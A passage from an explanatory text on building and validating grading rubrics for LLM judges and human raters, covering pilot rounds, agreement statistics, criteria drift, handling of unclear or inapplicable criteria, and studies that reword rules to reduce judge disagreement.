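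The test used an invented conversation in which a user says that a clinic's directory lists Desk Azure as the place to collect a visit summary, then asks where to collect it. The good reply names Desk Azure. The bad reply asks which desk the directory names and what the user is collecting.

Claude Haiku 4.5 marked both replies as "met". Its explanation for the bad reply correctly identified the follow-up questions as a reason to fail it, but concluded that the criterion was met, "meaning it fails the rubric requirement". Haiku had used "met" to mean that the fault was present.

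Han and Kim describe the explanation as coming before the verdict, but the output they reprint has the verdict first. If Haiku wrote them in that order, the explanation may have justified a verdict it had already given. GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, also marked both replies as passing, but it gave no explanation. It passed Han and Kim's checks once they raised that setting by one step.

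The criterion makes this mistake easy because "yes" means fail, "fail" means not met, and the judge has to keep both reversals in mind. A positive version removes them:

> The reply works with the information the user has already given.
> Met: it doesn't ask for more information or say what further information would help.
> Not met: it does at least one of these.

Only the good reply meets this criterion. The definitions are still needed, because a positive phrase can easily add a requirement. For example, "Answers the question using the information given" sounds similar, but it would fail an off-topic reply that asks for nothing, while the original criterion would pass it.

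Another solution is to ask about the fault directly and leave the reversal to software:

> Does the reply ask the user for more information, or say what further information would help? Answer yes or no.

The program then counts "no" as a pass. Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit can similarly give a fault a negative weight, so the score falls when the judge finds it. Either version would need testing on replies with and without follow-up questions, because one invented conversation can't show how often the original wording causes errors or whether the new wording prevents them.

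### Which advice carries over

The best-supported advice is to give the judge explicit criteria, define at least the ends of the scale, and not let a model add requirements that people didn't use. Relevant examples are usually worth trying, although some weaker judges gained nothing from them. Splitting up a rubric is less reliable across judges, since the same change helped one judge and hurt another on the same items. Stating criteria positively is a sensible precaution that takes little effort, but there is still little evidence for it.

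Changing a rubric's wording can't remove all disagreement between judges and people. On the instruction task, the tau between GPT-4o's scores and people's overall scores was 0.79 for replies where all three human raters agreed, 0.56 where two agreed, and 0.22 where all three differed.

The choice of judge can also matter more than the wording. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, with the same rubric and examples, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60 percent of the reference labels, GPT-5.4 nano 51 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 19 percent. Removing the examples or not shuffling the answer options changed each judge's result by less than five points. So it makes sense to choose the judge first, adjust the rubric to it, and retest the rubric whenever the judge changes.

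## How do pilot rounds improve a rubric?

A change of wording can help one judge and hurt another, so reading a rubric is not enough to tell whether it will work. Designers usually test it in a pilot round, a small trial in which raters grade a sample of items, and then use the raters' disagreements to revise it.

### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of the items that need grading and add some hard and rare cases. Set another sample aside as held-out items, which nobody looks at until the end.
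2. Have at least two raters grade every pilot item alone, without seeing each other's grades or knowing which system wrote the text.
3. Calculate agreement separately for each criterion.
4. Read every disagreement together with the raters' reasons.
5. Decide what caused each one: the wording, the item, different standards or a slip.
6. Edit the rubric where the wording or a missing rule was the cause.
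7. Have the raters grade fresh items with the new text, and go back to step 3 if it still needs work.
8. Freeze the text, give it a version number and measure agreement on the held-out items.
9. Rate the full set. This includes the pilot items, because their old grades came from earlier versions.

Adding hard cases to a pilot lowers the measured agreement, so the pilot figure doesn't describe ordinary items. Suppose raters agree on 95 percent of ordinary items and 70 percent of hard ones. Agreement would be 82.5 percent in a pilot where half the items are hard, but 92.5 percent on a full set where only a tenth are. Im dealt with this in the tau2-bench study by recording how heavily the sample of 120 episodes over-represented each kind of episode, which makes it possible to weight the results.

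For blind grading, Im gave annotators packets containing the company's policy, the conversation and the agent's changes to the database. The packets left out which model the agent used, the benchmark's answer and every judge's verdict. While preparing them, Im found that the software had cut off some database records, and remade all the packets.

A simpler check is worth running first with LLM judges. Han and Kim had each judge score 30 invented items, half of them clearly good and half clearly bad. A judge qualified only if it never scored the bad item in a pair above the good one and gave tied scores to at most one pair. If a judge fails on such easy items, its disagreements will reveal little about the rubric.

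### From a disagreement to an edit

Suppose two people grade 40 replies about leap years on the criterion "gives a reason" and disagree on 10 of them, so agreement is 75 percent. Their notes show three causes:

| Disagreements | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The reason is false, and only one rater counts it | Change the criterion to "gives a true reason" |
| 3 | Three unrelated oddities, such as a reason given only as a joke | Add a rule only if the case is likely to come up again |
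| 2 | One rater overlooked a reason at the end of the reply | Leave the rubric alone |

Sometimes it is better to change the items rather than the rubric. Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built *SCICONVBENCH*, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots ask scientists for missing information. After a pilot, they removed cases that were too trivial, left too much undetermined, or were solved well by every model. Removing unclear items can improve agreement, but the agreement figure then applies only to the clearer items that remain. If a rubric will later be used on unclear requests, the pilot should include some.

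### Why the same items can't test the edit

Suppose the team in the leap-year example writes rules for all three oddities and for false reasons, and the raters grade the same 40 replies again. The new rules settle eight disagreements, and the raters remember the two reasons they had overlooked, so agreement is now 100 percent.

On 40 new replies, the rule about false reasons still helps, but the rules about jokes and other oddities probably don't apply, and the new replies contain different oddities. With three disagreements over those and two from new slips, agreement is 35 out of 40, or 88 percent. The revision therefore improved agreement by about 13 percentage points, although regrading the old items made the gain look like 25 points.

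Regrading only the disputed items is a poor test of a revised rubric, because agreement can appear to improve even if the rubric hasn't changed. Suppose two raters each make random mistakes on 10 percent of pass-or-fail items. They will disagree on about 18 items out of 100. If they regrade those 18 with the same rubric, they will disagree again on about three. Combining these grades with the other 82 gives 97 percent agreement, although the raters would still agree on only 82 percent of new items.

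Held-out items avoid both problems as long as the team doesn't use them to revise the rubric. If the team reads the disagreements on these items and then edits the rubric, the items become pilot items, and the next test needs new ones.

Published improvements in agreement are often hard to interpret. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports that alpha rose from 0.70 in one round of rating to 0.86 in the next, and partly credits fuller guidelines. The rise is good evidence for the guidelines only if the summaries in the later round were new to the raters.

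Comparisons between projects are even weaker evidence that a revision helped. *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, reports an alpha of 0.75 among reviewers using a rubric that a language model had refined, while an earlier project reported 0.32 with the original criteria. *DETECT* cautions that the figures are not directly comparable because the datasets differ in size. A fairer test would randomly assign reviewers to the old or the new rubric and give both groups the same fresh texts.

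### Eight versions of one rubric

In *Using Generative AI to Enhance Community Support for Alternative Grading Practices*, Menon, Edwards and colleagues published the results of every revision, which few projects do. They wanted Google's Gemini to grade 30 short guides for teachers as the project's maintainer would. Each guide has five sections, each scored from 0 to 5 in half-point steps.

The team first had three chatbots score six guides. The chatbots' total scores for each guide were within a point of each other, which showed that they applied the rubric similarly, but not that they agreed with the maintainer. The team then tested eight versions of the rubric on all 30 guides, running Gemini five times per guide and taking its most common score. The table shows how many of these scores were within one point of the maintainer's.

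| Version | Main change | Intent (of 30) | Solution (of 30) | How to implement (of 30) | All five sections (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 23 | 21 | 20 | 111 |
| 2 | Negative examples added | 21 | 22 | 20 | 113 |
| 3 | Version 2 softened | 21 | 26 | 23 | 121 |
| 4 | "Intent" reworded | 28 | 23 | 26 | 128 |
| 5 | "Applicability" reworded | 27 | 25 | 22 | 128 |
| 6 | Best parts combined | 26 | 26 | 25 | 129 |
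| 7 | A new clause added | 25 | 19 | 22 | 116 |
| 8 | Test for generic advice added | 27 | 21 | 26 | 128 |

Some edits clearly addressed a fault in the rubric. Gemini had been marking down short, clear statements of a guide's purpose because the rubric prescribed their grammatical form. Version 4 replaced this with a criterion based on how much work a reader must do to find the purpose, and matches on that section rose from 21 to 28. For practical advice, version 8 added a question about whether any meaningful strategies would remain if all the generic instructions were removed.

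Other edits had side effects. Version 5 was meant to improve the scoring of "applicability", but it gained only one match there and lost four on "how to implement". The judge read the criteria for all five sections in one prompt, so changing one could affect the others, though some of the difference may be due to chance. Retesting every criterion after an edit, including the unedited ones, is therefore safer.

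The team adopted version 8 and reports 85.3 percent agreement for it. All 30 guides, including the six from the pilot, had shaped the rubric by then, so agreement on new guides could well be lower. The team also changed three of the maintainer's 150 scores after Gemini's explanations exposed inconsistencies in them. Those corrections may be justified, but they could have raised the reported agreement by up to two percentage points.

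The one-point tolerance also makes the figure easier to reach. The maintainer's scores for the "problem" section were all between 3 and 5, so a judge that gave every guide a 4 would have matched all 30. Gemini matched 28, which is no evidence that it can distinguish a good description of a problem from a poor one.

### How many items and how many rounds?

A pilot can only expose problems that occur in its sample. If 5 percent of items contain a problem, a random sample of 20 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance. A team needs about 3/p items for a 95 percent chance of seeing a problem that affects a share p of them. Adding rare cases to the sample reduces the number of items needed, but only for problems the team already suspects.

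Measuring agreement takes more items than finding faults in the rubric. With 100 held-out items and 85 percent agreement, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 78 to 92 percent. Alpha is even less certain for rare categories. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) notes that with 100 texts and a rare category, changing one label can shift alpha dramatically. Suppose two raters both find a safety violation in two of 100 replies and disagree about two more. Alpha is 0.66, which is below Krippendorff's lower cut-off. If one rater changes a single "no" to "yes", so that they agree on three violations and disagree about one reply, alpha rises to 0.85, which is above his higher cut-off.

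*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) gives two rules for when to stop revising guidelines against a set of reference labels. Revision ends when agreement reaches a threshold chosen in advance, or when the latest revision brings no gain. Under the second rule, Menon and colleagues would have stopped after version 5 and skipped three later versions that produced no net gain.

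A team that repeats pilot rounds until it reaches an agreement threshold may pass by luck. Suppose two raters would agree on 80 percent of items in the long run, and the target is 90 percent on 30 new items each round. They have about a 12 percent chance of reaching it by luck in any one round. Over five rounds, the chance of reaching it at least once is 48 percent, even if the edits to the rubric made no difference. Limiting the number of rounds reduces this risk, and a final test on held-out items can reveal a lucky result.

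The causes of the remaining disagreements are often more useful than the score for deciding whether to edit the rubric again. Another edit is worthwhile if several disagreements share a cause that better wording could fix. If they are mostly slips or unrelated oddities, more rules will make the rubric longer without helping much on new items. Menon and colleagues had two guides that Gemini scored too high under every version, and found that no edit could fix this without making the scores of the other 28 worse. They reported the two guides as exceptions and left the rubric unchanged.

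### Recalibration in the tau2-bench study

The two annotators, Im and a colleague, trained on a single practice episode before the guideline was frozen, so they ran into most of its problems during the actual labelling. Each labelled all 120 episodes on three questions. They agreed on 84 percent of episodes about whether the agent had handled the request correctly, and on 75 percent about whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone, but on only 65 percent about whether it had followed the company's policy.

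Their plan allowed for one meeting to clarify the criteria. They decided that an agent complies with the policy if its final result does, even if the agent made and corrected a mistake along the way. Each of them then labelled all 120 episodes again for policy compliance.

| Policy compliance | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.650 | 0.742 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 |
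| Gwet's AC1 | 0.315 | 0.595 |

Raw agreement and AC1 suggest that the meeting helped, but kappa suggests that it didn't. The new rule was more lenient, so both annotators marked more episodes as compliant, which raised kappa's estimate of chance agreement from 0.49 to 0.63.

Counts worked out from the published statistics favour the less optimistic reading. Disagreements fell from 42 to 31. After the meeting, both annotators judged the same 76 episodes compliant and the same 13 non-compliant. Those 13 were only 30 percent of the 44 episodes in which at least one annotator saw a violation, down from at least 42 percent before the meeting. Overall agreement rose because more episodes passed, but the annotators had not come closer to agreeing on which ones broke the rules.

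Even the gain in raw agreement may not carry over to other episodes, because the annotators relabelled the same episodes that had prompted the new rule. However, Im avoided the problem of repeated attempts by declaring a single recalibration in advance and holding no further rounds to reach a target. The annotators settled the remaining disagreements in a separate adjudication meeting.

### When grading changes the criteria

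Pilots also help people discover what they want from a reply. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this when nine software practitioners tried EvalGen, a tool for building automatic graders. The practitioners wrote criteria and marked outputs as good or bad for a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets.

Shankar and colleagues found that practitioners changed their criteria as they graded, and called this criteria drift. Some practitioners added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. One of these two also reported marking outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

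Two other practitioners found it useful to grade some outputs before choosing criteria, but drift continued afterward. One of those who had started with criteria said the tool should make everyone "look at at least 20 examples first".

Drift can distort a comparison even when there is only one rater. Suppose a rater grades 100 outputs from one model and then 100 from another, and 20 of each contain mostly, but not only, proper nouns. If the rater fails those 20 in the first set but has relaxed the criterion enough to pass them in the second, that change alone will make the second model's pass rate 20 percentage points higher. Shuffling the outputs before grading spreads the effect over both models. Regrading some early items at the end shows whether the rater's standard has changed. Agreement between raters may not show drift, because two raters who relax the criterion in the same way at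 the same time will still agree.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because people adapt them to whatever the model produces. Participants used the tool for at most 40 minutes, so the study can't show how much the criteria would still change after several rounds. Their argument is a reason to revisit a rubric when the chatbot changes, since a new model may make mistakes that didn't appear in the pilot.

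Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues later found similar behaviour in *MetricMate*, when they asked six people to read 50 exchanges with a hospital's patient-intake chatbot and write criteria for it. The participants started from their own expectations and revised their criteria as they read. They could easily point out bad replies but struggled to explain what was wrong with them. They also wanted different things from the chatbot. One thought it should skip expressions of sympathy, while two counted these as a strength.

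Gebreegziabher and colleagues designed a tool that lets users sort replies into groups, then suggests criteria that might explain the grouping. *EvalAssist* (2025) presents another tool for defining, testing and refining criteria. Because faster revision lets a user fit a rubric to a few familiar examples in minutes, it becomes more important to test the rubric on held-out items.

Drift also complicates comparisons over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers tuned an AI system to people's ratings of research ideas and collected new ratings in a later wave. They corrected for changes in the raters' standards before testing whether the system's ideas had improved. Without that correction, higher ratings from a more lenient second wave could be mistaken for better ideas.

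### Do the raters agree because of the rubric?

Raters who discuss their disagreements for several rounds may come to rely on shared rules that aren't in the rubric. For example, they might decide in a meeting that a reason copied from the user's question doesn't count, but never add this to the rubric. Someone who has only the rubric will then grade differently. Testing the same raters on held-out items won't reveal the problem, because they will agree on those items too.

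This objection applies to many high agreement figures. For instance, six experts helped develop a list of 14 ways that teams of AI agents fail, through repeated agreement studies that reached a kappa of 0.88. Such a figure shows that people involved in the work can apply the categories consistently, but not how well a newcomer would do with the written definitions.

The way to find out is to give the frozen rubric and the same held-out items to two new raters as well as two of the old ones. If the old raters agree with each other, the other comparisons show what the text contributes:

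| New raters with each other | New raters with old raters | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | High agreement | The text is enough to convey the standard |
| High agreement | Low agreement | The text is clear, but the old raters follow a different rule |
| Low agreement | Low agreement | The text is unclear, or applying it takes practice |

New raters make more slips, and a few practice items with explained answers can help them. If the rubric's training material includes those items, every later rater gets the same preparation. The team needs to avoid conventions that only the people at the meeting know.

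*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports something close to this test. Three new coders labelled texts from published studies without training, pilot coding or discussion. In the three studies where the original annotators had labelled the same yes-or-no concept as the new coders, the researchers found no systematic evidence that the new coders disagreed with the original annotators more than with each other. That is encouraging, but agreement among the new coders varied widely across the whole project and was sometimes below the usual cut-offs, and an old team's private rule is hard to detect when newcomers disagree a lot among themselves.

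An LLM judge is also like a new rater, since its only information about the meetings is what the prompt contains. If it keeps failing replies that the old raters pass, its explanations may point to an unwritten rule. But the judge may also be wrong, so new human raters give clearer evidence. Judges can't replace people in the pilot either. When Han and Kim clarified rubrics using only judges, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with people.

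### Freezing the text and recording the version

Each grade needs a record of the rubric version that produced it, because grades from different versions are not interchangeable. Im's annotators labelled the episodes under version 1.2 and relabelled policy compliance under version 1.3. At the adjudication meeting they added another rule for customers who confirm a request but leave before the agent carries it out. They applied it to all seven episodes it affected and wrote down a reason for each. A team can therefore still change a frozen rubric, provided it records each change and applies it to every item, including those already graded.

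*LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting how an LLM judge was built, includes several questions about the pilot: whether the test data contained hard cases, whether the developers reported their tuning results, whether they changed the criteria after tuning the judge, and what made them stop. The answers help a reader judge whether a reported figure comes from the final test or is the best of many attempts.

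For a judge, the record must also cover the model, its settings and the rest of the prompt. Menon and colleagues kept the output format and general instructions in one file and the scoring criteria in another, so they could revise the criteria without changing anything else. Recording the model's name may not be enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a provider can change a model's weights even when users have pinned a version. A team can check for this by periodically running the judge on a fixed set of graded items. If its verdicts change by more than they usually do between runs, while the rubric and settings have stayed the same, the judge has probably changed and needs testing again.

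## What should a rater do when a rule is unclear or does not apply?

Even after a pilot, some answers remain hard to grade. There are four common reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion doesn't apply | "Any source the reply cites must exist", but the reply cites none | A "not applicable" verdict |
| Evidence is missing | A user asks whether next year is a leap year, and the transcript has no date | Abstention, such as "cannot assess" |
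| The wording is vague | "The explanation is brief", with no limit given | Clearer wording |
| Several grades are defensible | A user asks how many leap years there are between 2096 and 2104, and the reply says two | Several permitted grades, or a default rule |

In the last example, the correct answer is two if the count includes 2096 and 2104, and zero if it doesn't, because 2100 is not a leap year. The rubric's author can decide how long a "brief" explanation may be, but can't know which count the user wanted. A default rule determines the verdict when the evidence or the wording doesn't, so it can also serve as a fallback for the other problems.

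"Not applicable" and "cannot assess" are easy to confuse. Suppose 20 of 100 replies cite a source, and 10 of those sources don't exist. The pass rate for citations is 50 percent if the other 80 replies are left out as not applicable, and 90 percent if they count as passes. Both figures can be useful, since the first describes how trustworthy the citations are and the second how often a user avoids a false one. "Cannot assess" fits a reply that is right or wrong but that the rater can't judge, such as an undated reply about next year. Leaving that reply out may hide an error.

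LLM judges don't always recognize when a criterion applies. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test set, the reference label for the specificity criterion was "not applicable" for 9 of 100 replies. The judge marked 16 replies "not applicable", including only 6 of those 9. Agreement on whether the criterion applied was 87 percent, but kappa was only 0.41.

Wrongly marking a criterion as not applicable can raise a score. A reply that passes four of five equally weighted criteria scores 0.8. If the judge marks the failed criterion as not applicable and the software skips it, the score rises to 1.

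### What a default rule changes

Suppose two raters grade 100 answers, of which 60 clearly pass, 20 clearly fail and 20 are unclear. If each rater tosses a coin for each unclear answer, they will agree on about 10 of those 20. The table compares this with three other ways of handling the unclear answers.

| Treatment of the 20 unclear answers | Agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
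| Both raters guess | About 90 percent | About 0.76 | About 70 percent |
| Default of "fail" | 100 percent | 1 | 60 percent |
| Default of "pass" | 100 percent | 1 | 80 percent |
| Both raters abstain, and the answers are left out | 100 percent | 1 | 75 percent |

Either default removes all disagreement, but it also moves the pass rate by ten percentage points.

The default can even change which of two chatbots scores higher. Suppose a second chatbot gives 70 clear passes, 30 clear fails and no unclear answers. Its 70 percent pass rate is higher than the first chatbot's if unclear answers count as fails (60 percent), but lower if they count as passes (80 percent). If raters also mark which answers were unclear, the team can report the first chatbot's pass rate as 60 to 80 percent, and readers can see that the ranking depends on the default.

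The default verdict for unclear cases should depend on which error is worse. If a criterion asks whether a reply gives a safe dose of a medicine, failing unclear replies is sensible because wrongly passing one could hurt someone. A team comparing writing styles has less reason to be strict. The team should choose the default before seeing the results, as it should with the distance function for Krippendorff's alpha.

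A default rule also works only if raters apply it to the same answers. Suppose each rater recognizes a random half of the 20 unclear answers as unclear, fails those, and guesses on the rest. Agreement on all 100 answers will average 92.5 percent, hardly better than if they had guessed on all 20. The rule therefore needs to specify when it applies.

*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, gives an LLM that audits multiple-choice questions a rule for unclear cases. The LLM labels each answer option correct or incorrect, or ambiguous if its status "cannot be decided from the item as written". One ambiguous option fails the whole set. But if the only problem is an unclear question, the set passes and the fault counts under a separate criterion, so that one flaw does not fail two criteria.

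Other defaults cover how the judge should read common phrases. Under the judge prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a reply fails a criterion with several parts if it misses any of them. But when a criterion gives examples after "such as" or "including", the reply doesn't have to contain them all. These rules apply to every criterion, so rubric writers don't have to repeat them.

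Default rules in software can override a judge's correct verdict without anyone noticing. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined a system that checks claims against evidence and can return "not enough information". Of the 33 remaining abstentions, 15 came from the judge itself, and the other 18 came from a software rule that replaced the judge's verdict. Across ten judges, such rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one.

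The software caused 18 of the 33 cases, so a new prompt couldn't have fixed those. With only the final verdicts, the judge would have seemed too cautious in all 33. Keeping the judge's original verdict alongside the final one shows which cases the software caused.

### Three ways to count "cannot assess"

Abstentions have to go somewhere when a team calculates agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch compare three common treatments using an invented table of 100 verdicts:

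| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Judge: cannot assess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: met** | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| **Person: unmet** | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| **Person: cannot assess** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

The first treatment excludes every answer for which either rater chose "cannot assess". That leaves 70 answers, and the raters agree on 50. The second counts "cannot assess" as "unmet", so the raters agree that 30 answers meet the criterion and that 20 + 5 + 5 + 10 = 40 don't. The third keeps "cannot assess" as a separate class, and the raters agree on 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 answers.

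| Treatment | Answers counted | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Share the person marked "met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 70 | 71 percent | 0.42 | 57 percent |
| Count as unmet | 100 | 70 percent | 0.39 | 45 percent |
| Third class | 100 | 60 percent | 0.37 | 45 percent |

For the third class, chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.365, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.37. The kappas are close in this example, but the pass rate changes by 12 percentage points.

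The three treatments measure different things. Excluding abstentions measures how well the raters agree when both give a verdict. As with other missing grades, this figure is usually too high if the raters skipped the answers that were hard to grade.

Counting abstentions as "unmet" suits a project that requires proof that a criterion is met, but it hides the difference between a failure and a case the judge couldn't decide. It also makes a rubric inconsistent if some criteria describe strengths and others describe faults. An abstention counts against the reply when the criterion describes a strength, but in its favor when the criterion describes a fault, such as "the reply contains a false claim", because "unmet" is then the good result.

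The third class, "cannot assess", shows whether raters also agree on when to abstain. The team must decide how serious each mismatch is. For example, "met" against "cannot assess" could count as much as "met" against "unmet", or only as a partial disagreement. The choice of correlation coefficient also starts to matter, because the various coefficients are identical for pass-or-fail grades but not for three classes.

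Rao and Callison-Burch recommend stating how answers without a verdict were treated and reporting coverage, the share of answers that received a verdict. Suppose one judge grades all 100 answers and gets 85 right, while another grades only the 50 easiest and gets 48 right. The second judge's accuracy is 96 percent, but the first might do equally well on those 50.

What happens to the skipped answers also matters. If a person grades the other 50 correctly, the second judge and the person together get 98 right, but this requires 50 human grades. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) makes the general point that when declined cases pass to another decision maker, the relevant results are those of the whole system.

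This arrangement works only if the judge abstains on the answers it would get wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared LLM raters with physicians. Under their rubric, the physicians were to abstain when they lacked the expertise for a confident verdict, and they abstained more on harder questions. The two LLM raters whose grades were closest to the physicians' never abstained, so their verdicts would have given no sign of which ones a physician needed to check. A higher abstention rate wouldn't necessarily help, since a judge can also abstain on answers it would have graded correctly.

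*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* summarizes earlier research on question answering, in which large models tended to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they had too little information, and small models sometimes abstained even when they had enough. A "cannot assess" option therefore needs its own test. A team can remove the necessary evidence from some pilot items and check whether the judge chooses that option. A verdict on such an item isn't always a mistake, though, because the model may have learned the answer in training.

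### When more than one grade is reasonable

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study rating indeterminacy, which occurs when a rater considers more than one grade correct for an item. They trace it to missing context or an incomplete definition of the quality being graded. It can produce disagreement between people who see an item the same way. For example, two raters may both think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable labels for a comment, but choose differently because the form allows only one.

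Guerdan and colleagues propose asking for a response set instead, meaning every grade the rater considers reasonable. Suppose 100 people label a comment, and 60 choose "toxic". At least two situations could produce that result:

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "toxic" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 60 people | 40 people | 0 people | 60 people |
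| Situation 2 | 40 people | 20 people | 40 people | 60 people |

In the second situation, half of the 40 people who accept both labels choose "toxic". In the first situation, 60 percent of people consider "toxic" reasonable, compared with 80 percent in the second. A forum that removes comments when at least 70 percent of people would accept "toxic" should keep the comment in the first situation and remove it in the second, but it can't distinguish them from the single labels, which are identical.

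Guerdan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Under their model of how raters choose, single grades show how common each response set is only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every possible response set has its own option. A yes-or-no question becomes fully specified if it has a "maybe" option and raters are told to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

If a default rule requires raters to choose "no" whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, a "no" could mean either a clear no or an unclear case. On longer scales, offering a separate option for each possible set of reasonable grades is impractical, since a five-point scale has 31 such sets. It is simpler to let raters tick every grade they consider reasonable.

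To see whether this affects the choice of judge, Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked each model for single grades and for response sets, ten times per item. The models resolved unclear cases very differently. When a model labelled a summary "not fluent", the chance that it also considered "fluent" reasonable ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

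They then used various agreement measures to choose the best judge, and checked how well it filtered out unwanted content and estimated how common a quality was. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's single labels. But its filtering decisions were 30 percent less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's, even though Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight on single labels.

That 30 percent is an upper figure, and it depends on how Guerdan and colleagues reconstructed the response sets. The datasets contained only single human labels, so the researchers assumed that a certain share of the people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and tried a range of shares. They had also selected toxicity comments on which people disagreed a lot, so the effect would probably be smaller for ordinary comments.

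The size of the problem also depended on the agreement measure. Measures that reduce the human labels to one majority label led to poor choices of judge even when the assumed share was small. The best measure that used the full distribution of single labels did almost as well as response sets until the share reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The study is therefore good evidence that judges handle unclear cases differently, but weaker evidence of how much a real project would lose by using single labels.

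Fully specifying the task may also save human work. In simulations, one human rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on one that was only partly specified. Raters may find it easier to give response sets for yes-or-no questions, because they no longer have to decide close calls, but with many options they have to consider each one.

### Telling judges how to read a rule

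Courts also face vague rules, and they use established principles to interpret them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) adapts 12 of these principles into instructions for LLM judges. One is to read each word in its ordinary sense. Another is to follow the purpose of the rule, even if that means departing from the literal text.

A panel of five open models judged conversations against 56 rules reworded from Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude, such as "Your response must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit." For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations tested when they had no instructions on how to interpret the rules.

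A judge that isn't told how to interpret an unclear rule may still favor one reading. He et al. tested five models on conversations where a narrow and a broad reading of a rule led to opposite verdicts. Without instructions, all five tended towards the broad reading, though most preferred the narrow one for a few rules.

He and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy, which for a yes-or-no verdict is 0 when all judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. A panel of five has an entropy of 0.72 when it splits four to one and 0.97 when it splits three to two. They tested the instructions on the five rules that caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 real chatbot conversations. The table shows average entropy with no instruction and with whichever of the 12 instructions worked best for each rule.

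| Rule, in short | No instruction | Best instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equal treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Disagreement fell by only a quarter to a third, and no single instruction was best for every rule. The instruction to follow a rule's purpose reduced entropy from 0.59 to 0.40 for the rule on assumptions about the user, but for the rule on human control, entropy was 0.66, slightly higher than with no instruction. A team that wants to use such instructions has to test them on each criterion.

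He and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules. A small language model proposed new wordings, and an automatic procedure favoured those that reduced disagreement. In one version, the procedure also rewarded the model for staying close to the original text. This time the "panel" was one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reading each rule under the 12 instructions in turn. The table shows average entropy on the same 5,000 conversations, which were not used in the rewriting.

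| Rule, in short | Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and reputation | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These drops are much larger, but they don't prove that rewriting works better than interpretive instructions. The two experiments used different rules, and one model following 12 instructions may agree with itself more than five separate models agree with each other.

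### Were the consistent verdicts more correct?

He and colleagues had no correct verdicts to compare the judgements with, so their results show that the judgements became more consistent, but not whether they became more accurate.

The original rule on torture required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision says that it must not "promote or condone" it. A reply to a request for a pasta recipe doesn't oppose torture, so it fails a literal reading of the original, but a rater who considers the rule's purpose might pass it. The reply clearly meets the revised rule. Most everyday conversations have nothing to do with torture, so much of the agreement gained after the revision probably consists of easy passes. Entropy doesn't correct for chance agreement, and a panel that passed every response would get a perfect score of 0.

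The revision may still be the better rule, since few people would want a chatbot to condemn torture in a recipe. But it is also weaker, because a neutral reply to someone who praises torture might meet the revised rule and fail the original. Letting raters answer "not applicable" would have covered the recipe and kept the stronger requirement for conversations where it applies.

He and colleagues asked seven people whether the revisions had substantially changed the rules' meaning. Each person gave 1 if the meaning was mostly the same, −1 if it had changed significantly and 0 if they were unsure. The torture revision averaged 0.43, so opinions were divided. Revisions of the two rules about threats and risks to humanity, from the same version of the method, averaged 1.

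Another version, which didn't reward staying close to the original, turned the rule on minimizing long-term risks for humanity into a requirement to include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges could easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but that has little to do with long-term risk. The seven people rated this revision −0.86 on average.

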